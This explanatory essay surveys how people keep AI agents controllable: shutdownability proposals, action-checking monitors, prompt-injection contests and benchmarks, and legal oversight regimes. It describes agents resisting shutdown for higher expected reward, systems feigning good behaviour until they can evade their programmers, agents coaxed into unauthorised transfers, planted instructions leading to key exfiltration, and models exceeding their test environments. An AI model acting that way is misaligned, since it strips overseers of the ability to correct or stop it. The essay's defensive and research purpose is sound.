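In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley makes his own proposal, which does not rely on the agent's uncertainty or its respect for people. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of the agent's run until shutdown. The agent may prefer a productive week to a wasted week, but it has no preference between any week-long run and any two-week run. Thornley defines preference as a pattern of choice in which the agent always picks the option it prefers and picks at random when it has no preference.

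In practice, an agent usually chooses between actions that make early shutdown more or less likely, rather than choosing outright how long it will run. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. He compares this to a customer at an ice cream shop where a wheel decides the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

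Thornley's example is about paperclips, but it works equally well for storage. The agent can work normally this week and save $1,000, or it can spend the week making itself harder to switch off and save nothing. If it is still running next week, it will save $2,000 that week. Its chance of still running then is 10% if it works normally and 90% if it resists.

| | Saved if it stops after one week | Saved if it stops after two weeks | Average saving |
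|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Resist shutdown | $0 | $2,000 | $1,800 |

An agent that maximised its average saving would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each possible length of the run. Working normally is better whether the run lasts one week or two, so the agent works normally and allows the shutdown. Since resistance nearly always uses some time or resources, Thornley expects such agents to allow shutdown in almost all situations.

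He discusses some exceptions. An agent could block a shutdown button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it, so he recommends several buttons. It might also create other agents that resist shutdown. His conditions do not rule this out, though he thinks exact copies would share the agent's indifference and people would probably notice attempts to build anything else.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested the training method on two small language models. The reward for a task shrinks if the model keeps choosing the same length, so the model learns to vary the length while still doing well at each one it chooses. They then offered the models new choices in which delaying shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score at each length. Training cut the average probability of delaying shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model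 and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. This is encouraging because the models had not been trained on such gambles, but 0.30 is still far from Thornley's theory, in which the agent would never choose the delay.

Thorstad mainly objects to what the agent gives up. He compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Replying to a similar case, Thornley says the reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, such as staying out of jail, and his agent has no such preference about how long it runs. That answers the charge of irrationality, but Thorstad also worries that the agent would be less useful, because it chooses between a short run and a long one at random even when the long one would let it do much more good.

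For the storage agent this seems tolerable, because the company can keep it running. Thornley's extension of the theory to long-term investment has a less obvious drawback. The extended agent ignores how likely each length is, as long as it is possible. It might begin a migration that brings benefits only in the second week, even if the manager was almost certain to stop the agent after the first. Whether the training is worth this drawback depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, which Thorstad disputes.

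### Agents that want to stop

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the system's primary goal. A system that could easily switch itself off would be useless, so developers would put the switch out of reach and give the system useful work as its secondary goal. The system would do this work while it was too weak to reach the switch, but if it became dangerously capable, it would reach the switch and shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, had proposed much the same idea, also as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

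The design needs an inner barrier that a system with any worrying ability could cross, with the switch just beyond it, and an outer barrier as strong as developers can make it. Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would then build a dangerous system, but the proof takes a lot for granted. Every dangerous ability must come with an easier way to reach the switch. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can reach the switch but isn't yet dangerous. That system must press the switch at once, and people must then stop building stronger ones.

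Conitzer doubts these assumptions. Developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier until the system went back to work. The system might also look for a destructive way to end its own existence, or stop after people had come to depend on it. Soares and colleagues also worried that a system that wants to be switched off might threaten people until they comply. Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds.

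In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give the agent a different reason to hand over control. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything unfamiliar. Whenever its expected reward falls below a fixed level, the software passes control to a trusted mentor, who could be a person. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, and that its own choices never trigger certain simple kinds of new event before a mentor has triggered them. The proofs apply to an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly, and they guarantee its safety only if the mentors are safe.

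### What developers ask for

The large AI companies have taken a less mathematical approach and written down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its highest priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree or refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong. But Anthropic asks it not to use deception or sabotage to get its way, and not to resist shutdown or retraining.

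Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a confident agent has little reason to defer to a fallible person. Anthropic accepts that its rule could sometimes prevent Claude from doing something good, but considers the rule justified because people can't yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to trust it with exceptions.

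OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come before developers' instructions, which come before users' instructions. OpenAI also tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, and specifically forbids them to pursue self-preservation, shutdown avoidance or resource gathering as ends in themselves.

Under either set of rules, if the manager tells a storage agent to stop halfway through a migration, the agent should stop, although it could warn that some files are in an unsafe state. The rules describe the behavior the companies want, but a model may learn something else from its training.

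### Whether anyone can tell what a system wants

The main objection to relying on motives is that an agent that wants to be corrected and an agent that behaves well only because it expects correction could pass all the same tests. Soares and colleagues describe a system that acts as its programmers wish until it is powerful enough to avoid them. Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective but does so only in the situations developers evaluate. Evaluations such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) can measure whether agents shut down, but passing a test doesn't show why an agent behaved well.

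One reply is to aim for motives that are easier to instil and test. Thornley's condition specifies very little about what an agent should value, so he thinks it may be easier to train than full agreement with human aims. Since he defines preferences by choices, testers can also look for them directly, though they still have to assume that the agent will choose the same way when the stakes are real.

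Partial success may also help. Thornley points out that even a weak and patchy dislike of resisting shutdown gives resistance a downside for the agent, and his agents avoid resistance that has any downside for them. Conitzer would use the shutdown goal alongside other safety measures, so that it would matter mainly if they failed.

Anthropic treats deference as insurance, so that people can still correct Claude's values if training gets them wrong. But the same training has to produce both the values and the deference, so a fault in it could spoil both. Deference might be more robust because it is simpler than the whole of human ethics, but Soares and colleagues had trouble specifying even a shutdown button, so I hesitate to count on that.

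Ignoring a system's motives would not remove the uncertainty either. If the system can get around its restraints, the company is relying on it not to try. The argument for shaping motives is therefore strongest for systems much more capable than the people overseeing them, whose motives are also likely to be the hardest to test. The storage company is in an easier position because, although it can't inspect its agent's motives, it can test whether a particular safeguard blocks a deletion.

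## The view that control comes from checking each action

The storage company could write "never delete anything the finance department uses" into its agent's instructions. The model might follow that sentence, misapply it or lose track of it. The company could instead build the rule into the software that carries out deletions, which would then block every attempt by the agent to delete finance's database.

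The main argument for controlling AI systems through action checks is that a model may not follow an instruction, but a check outside the model can block an action whatever the model's goals. A company can block a bad action without finding out whether the agent has a harmful goal, has a wrong belief about who reads a database, or is following instructions that an attacker planted in a file, which is known as prompt injection. The check doesn't improve the agent, which may attempt the action just as often, but the blocked attempts do no damage.

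*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. A fixed policy outside the model determined whether each requested transfer went through. In the easiest tier, where the policy allowed almost anything, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. The model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, and the policy blocked only five of the rest. In the hardest tier, none of 879 attempts succeeded. In several sessions of the contest, participants persuaded the model to request a transfer, but the policy denied it.

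The zero result is less impressive than it sounds. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops the system, says the hardest tier's policy grants no capabilities and sets a limit of zero dollars, so it would also block legitimate transfers. The contest shows that a fixed rule holds even after someone has persuaded the model, but not that the rule can distinguish legitimate transfers from illegitimate ones.

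### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions. The usual defence was a barrier around the whole system, which did not protect against a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs. An AI agent is in much the same position as that user, because it needs access to be useful.

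The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. In the storage agent's row, the entry for the old database might say "read" but not "delete". Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

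- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The commercial systems of the time failed this test. Anderson's example is a Honeywell operating system that ran mostly with its memory checks suspended and had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. He also warns that trying to break into a system can reveal flaws but can't show that the system is secure. The same caution applies to the 879 failed attempts on the banking agent.

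Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, named the requirement to check every access to every object "complete mediation". The requirement covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Users soon complain if someone forgets to grant a permission, but perhaps nobody notices when a system allows access because someone forgot to prohibit it. Liu's Default-Block applies much the same idea to AI actions.

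*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the tool call is the natural place for complete mediation. An agent given a broad credential at the start of a task can use it for things nobody had in mind, whereas a decision at each call can take account of who wants the action, what it acts on and what task it is for.

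But a script that the agent writes and runs might delete files without a further tool call. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and puts the monitor at the machine's boundary. Tool calls and scripts then reach the monitor as the same kinds of file or network operation. The monitor adds less than two milliseconds to each operation.

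This partly answers Soares and colleagues, who expected capable systems to find routes that their designers had missed, because the monitor has to cover only a few channels out of the machine rather than anticipate every plan. Hempel and colleagues hold that no effect gets out without the monitor's release, even if the agent is fully hostile. However, they assume that the agent cannot escape the virtual machine and has no hidden channel to the outside, and those are the assumptions a much more capable system would be most likely to break.

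### From a proposed action to a decision

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the basic cycle of such a monitor. With referral to a person and a log added, it has five steps:

1. The monitor intercepts the tool call and suspends it.
2. It projects the effect, by computing the state the system would be in if the call went ahead.
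3. It compares the projected state with the policy.
4. It allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person. After a denial, it discards the projected state and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can try something else.
5. It records the decision.

The second step requires a reliable description of what each tool does. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) suggest "effect contracts" that list what a tool may read, change and send, and to whom. If a contract omits an effect, the check can miss it. A contract can also become wrong when the tool changes, for example if a supplier's tool keeps its name but starts forwarding data to another company.

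Uchibeke writes the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its parameters and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed record of its identity, capabilities and limits. Π is the policy, a set of rules about calls of that kind. The function returns a decision D, which is to allow, deny or escalate to a person, and a log entry L. It should have five properties:

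- Determinism: the same inputs always produce the same decision, because no AI model takes part in the evaluation.
- Completeness: every valid set of inputs produces a decision.
- Fail-closed: the decision is to deny if the passport is invalid or the policy is unavailable.
- Non-bypassability: the call cannot run unless the decision is to allow it.
- Auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

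Completeness is much weaker than complete mediation because it guarantees an answer only for calls that reach the function. Uchibeke acknowledges that whether calls can bypass the function depends on the surrounding software, as it does for Liu's gate, and that nobody can prove non-bypassability from the algorithm alone.

The check is deterministic because the rules are simple. They can compare numbers and look up items in lists, but they cannot loop or use any information outside their inputs. This makes the check fast, with a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, and lets an auditor reproduce any decision. It also means a badly written rule will give the same wrong answer every time. The escalation branch exists only in the specification so far, so a company that wants human approval has to build it.

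### Three proposals from the storage agent

Suppose the storage company adopts this policy:

1. The agent may list databases and read their costs and access records.
2. It may delete a database if nobody has opened it for 400 days and a tested copy exists.
3. It may move a database to slower, cheaper storage if the head of the department that owns it approves the move.
4. The check denies everything else.

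The limit of 400 days is there to catch databases that people use once a year. The agent now makes three proposals:

| Proposed action | Relevant facts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| List all databases with their monthly costs | Rule 1 permits it | Allow |
| Delete the old database | Finance opened it ten weeks ago, and there is no copy | Deny |
| Move the old database to slower storage | Finance owns it, and its head has not yet replied | Refer |

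The check takes the date of the last visit from the database server's own records, so the agent's mistaken report that the database is unused doesn't affect the second decision. The denial includes a reason, which may be why the agent then proposes the cheaper storage. That request goes to someone who knows about the quarterly work and might agree to the move once the tax return is filed. The move saves the company some money, though less than deleting the database would.

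The policy works here because the server records finance's visits. If finance read the data through a monthly export that another program produced, the record might show no visits by finance, and the check would rely on information as poor as the manager's.

### Four families of method

The example also leaves open where the rules come from and what happens when the agent passes work to another agent. Zhou and Zhang sort recent research into four types of method that cover different parts of the problem.

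**Policy specification and derivation** produces the rules. People can write them by hand, or software can extract them from a company's policy documents. A system called Conseca derives them from the task and from context that someone has designated as trusted, so a web page the agent reads cannot add a permission. Other systems predict which permissions a user would grant, based on earlier choices.

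**Identity and delegation** checks establish whose authority an agent is using. If the storage agent asks a second agent to look for duplicate files, the second agent needs permission to read but not to delete. Some systems issue signed credentials that a holder can narrow before passing them on but can never widen. In another design, a separate custodian keeps the password and carries out only the operation the user approved, so the agent never holds the password.

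**Action and resource enforcement** includes the checks described so far. Progent checks tool calls and their arguments, while ceLLMate intercepts web requests from browser agents. A check's placement determines what it can detect. A check on web requests can detect traffic that never appeared as a tool call, but someone has to work out which requests amount to "making a purchase".

**Information-flow control** follows data after an agent has read it. The storage agent may have to open payroll files to find duplicates, but that shouldn't allow it to send them to an outside compression service. The CaMeL system separates planning from data processing and tracks each value's origin so that a check can consider it before a tool runs.

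A company that used all four could still lose a restriction between them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the software then issues a credential that merely permits sending mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as

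α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects that these allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ contains everything the policy permits. So the credentials and checks must allow only what the policy permits. They may also block some of what it permits, which is inconvenient but safe.

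### What a check can enforce in principle

Even a check that sees every action has to decide before it knows what the agent will do next. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what this rules out. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy, and showed that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ a particular run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. Then Γ is a safety property if

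σ ∉ Γ ⇒ for some i, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, a monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. The rule "never delete a database that has no copy" is also a safety property.

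A monitor that checks each action cannot enforce the rule "finance must eventually get its records." However long finance has been waiting, the records could still arrive later, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. A deadline solves this, because "finance must get its records within an hour" can be violated at a definite moment. Rules about information are harder to fix. Whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor has access only to the run that actually happens. In practice, it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages.

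Enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one too. Schneider points out that the strictest rule, which forbids everything, satisfies every safety property but leaves the program doing nothing. The hardest tier of Uchibeke's contest came close to forbidding everything.

Schneider's monitors can only let a step through or halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that a monitor can enforce more than safety properties if it can also suppress an action and insert it later. Suppose the storage agent moves a database by removing it from one server and then writing it to another, and the rule is that a write must follow every removal. If a halting monitor allows the removal, the database is lost if the agent stops there, but if it forbids the removal, the agent can't move the database at all. A monitor that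 can delay actions holds the removal until the agent issues the write, then releases both in a safe order.

The monitor that Hempel and colleagues built applies this to AI agents. It can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. In their example, an agent setting up software follows an untrusted guide and installs a small script. Many legitimate guides ask for the same thing, so the policy can neither approve the script nor reasonably forbid it. The monitor defers the change by making it in a temporary copy that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on. When the script later tries to send out a private key, the policy doesn't allow it, and a separate judge, either an AI model or a person, discards the script.

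The monitor can easily hold file changes. It can also hold an outgoing request if the agent doesn't need the reply, by giving the agent a stand-in result. But if the agent needs a real answer to continue, a person or an automated system has to decide immediately whether to allow the request.

Hempel and colleagues tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time without a defence and 2.7% of the time with the monitor. When there was no attack, the agent completed 82.7% of its tasks without the monitor and 85.1% with it. A strict version that refused everything it couldn't approve under the policy stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. Holding effects back and judging them later therefore let the agent complete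 about twice as many tasks with little or no loss of security.

The benchmark used simulated tools, so the experiment tested the decisions but not the virtual machine. On another benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for an undefended agent. The rate was lower mostly because later steps depended on effects that the monitor was still holding.

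The storage company could delay a deletion without new technology by making the old database unreadable for four months before deleting it. Finance would complain at its next quarterly visit, and someone would restore access. This costs four months of storage fees, and it works only because the company can make the database readable again.

### Where checks fall short

People have to write the rules, and they are bad at it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users who must translate their aims into a very different language will make errors. The storage company's second rule contains such an error. It lets the agent delete old tax records that the law requires the company to keep, because those records might go unopened for years. Denying by default doesn't help, because the rule's permission is too broad, and nobody will complain until the tax office asks for the records. Requiring a tested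 copy helps, as long as the company keeps the copy.

Zhou and Zhang add that an agent often discovers what it needs only as it works, so nobody can write a complete set of permissions at the start. They suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent first receives permission to look around, then proposes a plan with the specific permissions it needs. A person can judge a short list of named databases more easily than an abstract rule about all of them. People still have to write rules, but they can write some of them later, when they know more about what the agent needs.

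A more basic difficulty is that harm depends on what an action means and what follows from it. A rule about recipients can't distinguish two emails to the same customer, even if one quotes a ruinous price. Uchibeke says that the system does not protect against harmful content or against permitted actions with unintended side effects. Defenders of action checks can reply that many serious harms have signs that a simple rule can detect, such as a large sum, an unknown recipient or a missing backup. That seems right for payments and deletions, but it is much less convincing for an agent that gives advice or writes software, where nearly all the risk is in the content.

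Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to harm. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that most existing policy engines cannot deal with this, because they evaluate each request without a record of earlier ones. Suppose two storage agents are removing duplicates, and each asks to delete a different one of the two copies of a customer file. Each check finds that another copy exists and allows the deletion, so both copies are deleted even though neither agent broke a rule.

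A shared record would prevent this. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem in which two agents each have permission to buy an item and the user wants only one. They solve it by checking the remaining allowance and reserving it in a single indivisible step, so the second agent finds nothing left. For the storage agents, the first request would reserve the right to delete a copy and the second would fail. This works well for anything one can count, but sequences of different actions are harder because someone has to think of the dangerous combination in advance. Surapani and colleagues name two main gaps that remain: enforcement while the agent runs and limits on combined effects.

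Saltzer and Schroeder were already suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then. Wu and colleagues address this problem by turning each approval into a grant that works once and can expire or be revoked. Their rules treat missing, expired or contradictory evidence as a reason not to proceed. They tested a small implementation in which 32 processes tried to use the same grant at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 trials.

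Such a grant can stop the agent from acting on last week's approval, but revoking it may not stop an action already under way. Zhou and Zhang consider a request that receives no reply before the user withdraws permission. The withdrawal prevents a second attempt, but nobody knows whether the first one went through. The company then has to check with the service, and until it finds out, it should assume that the action may have taken effect.

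Finally, strict rules block useful work, as the 42.7% shows. Deferral is one answer. Tallam offers responses beyond allowing and denying, including pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions, changing the details of the action and rolling it back afterwards. For example, a check could respond to a request to delete a whole database by permitting the deletion of only one duplicated table.

Zhou and Zhang would also have the agent look for a less intrusive plan before anyone relaxes a rule. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g to an acceptable standard q, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions the agent has. The agent should look for

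π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

If compressing old log files would save nearly as much as deleting a database, the agent can do its job within the existing rules. It should ask for more authority only when it finds no such plan.

### Fixed rules and learned checks

Several of these limits arise because fixed rules are simple. A learned check, usually another AI model, can read the email with the ruinous price and detect the problem. Anthropic, for example, has an automatic check of this kind. But a learned check sometimes makes mistakes, and an attacker who can influence its input may be able to change its decision.

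Combining the two takes some care. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider a rule that an agent may not send confidential material to an outside service. A detector gives one message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and another a 0.25 probability. If the monitor treats anything below 0.5 as safe, both messages pass and the agent may send them together. Yet if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is

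1 − (0.55 × 0.75) ≈ 0.59

and if the two are never confidential at the same time, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. By rounding each probability to a yes or no too early, the monitor has hidden a risk that is above its own limit.

Their monitor instead carries the probabilities through the whole sequence of actions and computes an upper bound on the risk, without assuming that the detector's errors are independent. If the bound is below the limit, the true risk must be as well. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change how often the detectors fail, which is a strong assumption about a learned check.

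Hempel and colleagues give the learned part less power. Fixed rules are applied first, and an AI judge then releases or refuses only the effects that the rules leave open. The judge can never overturn a refusal by the rules, and the monitor treats an unreadable answer from the judge as a refusal. Against an attacker that kept rewriting its planted instructions, 8.8% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. These attacks succeeded in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge mistook the attacker's text for the user's wishes. The experiment used no absolute prohibitions, and well-chosen ones might have lowered the figure.

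This division of labour seems sensible for the storage company. A fixed rule should check whether a copy exists, since that is a matter of fact and a mistake could be permanent. A learned check could compare a proposed move with what the manager asked for. The company would then depend on a model's judgment again, but this model has no tools, and the worst it can do is approve an action that the fixed rules don't block.

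## The view that control is human authority backed by law

Suppose the storage company's faulty rule lets its agent delete tax records that the law required the company to keep, and no copy survives. The agent followed its instructions and the check applied the company's rule correctly, so neither malfunctioned. The tax office will want an explanation from whoever wrote the rule or put the agent to work under it.

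Some people think control consists of this kind of answerability. A fixed rule and a trained disposition both implement somebody's decision about what a system may do. On this view, that decision is legitimate only if whoever made it had the right to, the people it affects can challenge it, and whoever made it faces consequences if it goes wrong. A company can appoint a decision-maker on its own, but it can also ignore complaints and quietly change the rule. Law makes that harder, because a court or regulator can demand an explanation and impose a penalty.

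In a small case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had wrongly said that the customer could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The ruling gave the airline a reason to make the chatbot more accurate, though it did not directly improve the chatbot's accuracy.

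In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) of New York University would build policy around this idea. They consider hard technical guarantees practically impossible, and would rather have legislation and company self-monitoring govern how people use AI and the consequences. Their example is Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. They seem right that responsibility has to rest with people. But a penalty can't restore a deleted database, so the law also has to give people a reason to prevent the harm.

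### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires whenever a screen says so is part of the process, but few people would call that meaningful control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what was missing. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control their actions when the actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for machines:

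- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, however much software lies between the people and the outcome.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

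A test for tracking is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. Suppose the storage agent called the old database unused because nobody had changed it for two years. If the finance department had read it yesterday and needed it again tomorrow, the agent would still have proposed deleting it. Its behaviour tracked the company's reason to save money but not the finance department's reason to keep the records.

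The action check would have changed this, because it looks up the last visit in the server's own records. The agent would have had no more information, but the agent and the check together would have responded to finance's visits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions, so the company could meet the tracking condition without retraining anything.

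Tracing fails in a different way, because what it requires of one person was split between two. The manager who approved the deletion expected to answer for it, but did not know that the agent judged use by the date of the last change. The engineer who set up the agent knew this, but assumed that the manager was responsible. The company could fix this by giving the decision to one person who has learned how the agent judges use, can see the access records, and knows who will ask if the records disappear.

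Whether the company can stop the agent is a separate test. The storage agent failed both conditions, although its stop button worked throughout. A car's automatic emergency brake may pass both even though it acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, because its designers understand it and it responds to what drivers and pedestrians care about.

Tracing may invite companies to appoint a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Tracing should rule this out because it requires the responsible person to be able to understand the system, but a company could send a manager on a half-day course and claim that this meets the requirement.

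The tracking condition is vague about whose reasons count. When the manager's reasons conflict with finance's, a system can't track both, and the condition doesn't determine which should take priority. Law settles some of these conflicts in advance. If tax law sets a retention period, the manager's wish to save money doesn't count until that period ends.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Governments have begun to write such duties down, but nothing they have agreed or proposed would clearly have prevented the storage company's deletion.

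The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duty of human oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

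Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, which is a weaker check at the point of action than requiring them to approve its actions first. A recruiter can read a ranking of job applicants and ignore it. But if an agent's output is a tool call that the harness runs immediately, the overseer has almost no time to disregard it, and the power to reverse a deletion is of little use without a copy. Article 14 also requires oversight to match the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy. One could argue that this implies prior approval for actions that nobody can undo, but no court has had to decide, because the duties don't apply yet.

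The article requires human confirmation before action in only one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, the organisation using it may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police and migration authorities.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet safety rules, such as medical devices. The storage agent would probably not fall into either category, though it might if the company also used it to decide which employees to dismiss.

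### The White House accord

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should assess it independently. A board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the problems they find are fixed.

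On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for a "nonbinding accord", in the words of the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are therefore due before the standards they would presumably use to judge the companies. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing the December date.

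The accord's provision closest to the point of action is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. But the accord leaves the method to the companies. An auditor might discover that a company runs its agents without any check on their actions, but would have no power to install one. Most of the accord is therefore oversight of control, in Manheim and Homewood's terms. It also covers only the companies that develop frontier models, not a customer such as the storage company.

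The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws. Until such laws pass, a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment, but nobody outside the company can make it comply.

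### Burnham's principle and the institute's letter

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out the broader principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" he wants other countries to accept. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes to turn these guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

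Only the ability to step in concerns the point of action. To step in before the storage agent deleted a database, someone would have to notice the problem in time, and something would have to delay the deletion while they decided. The principles don't specify how either would happen. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which could mean anything from an employee approving each deletion to a minister approving each new model.

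The principle is stated more confidently than the advice behind it, which came from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told Burnham that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgment that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They had no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

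Faisal (2026) quotes more of the letter in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, including De Zoete and Burnikell's statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also expect that AI systems may take over more of AI development while people become less able to monitor them. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

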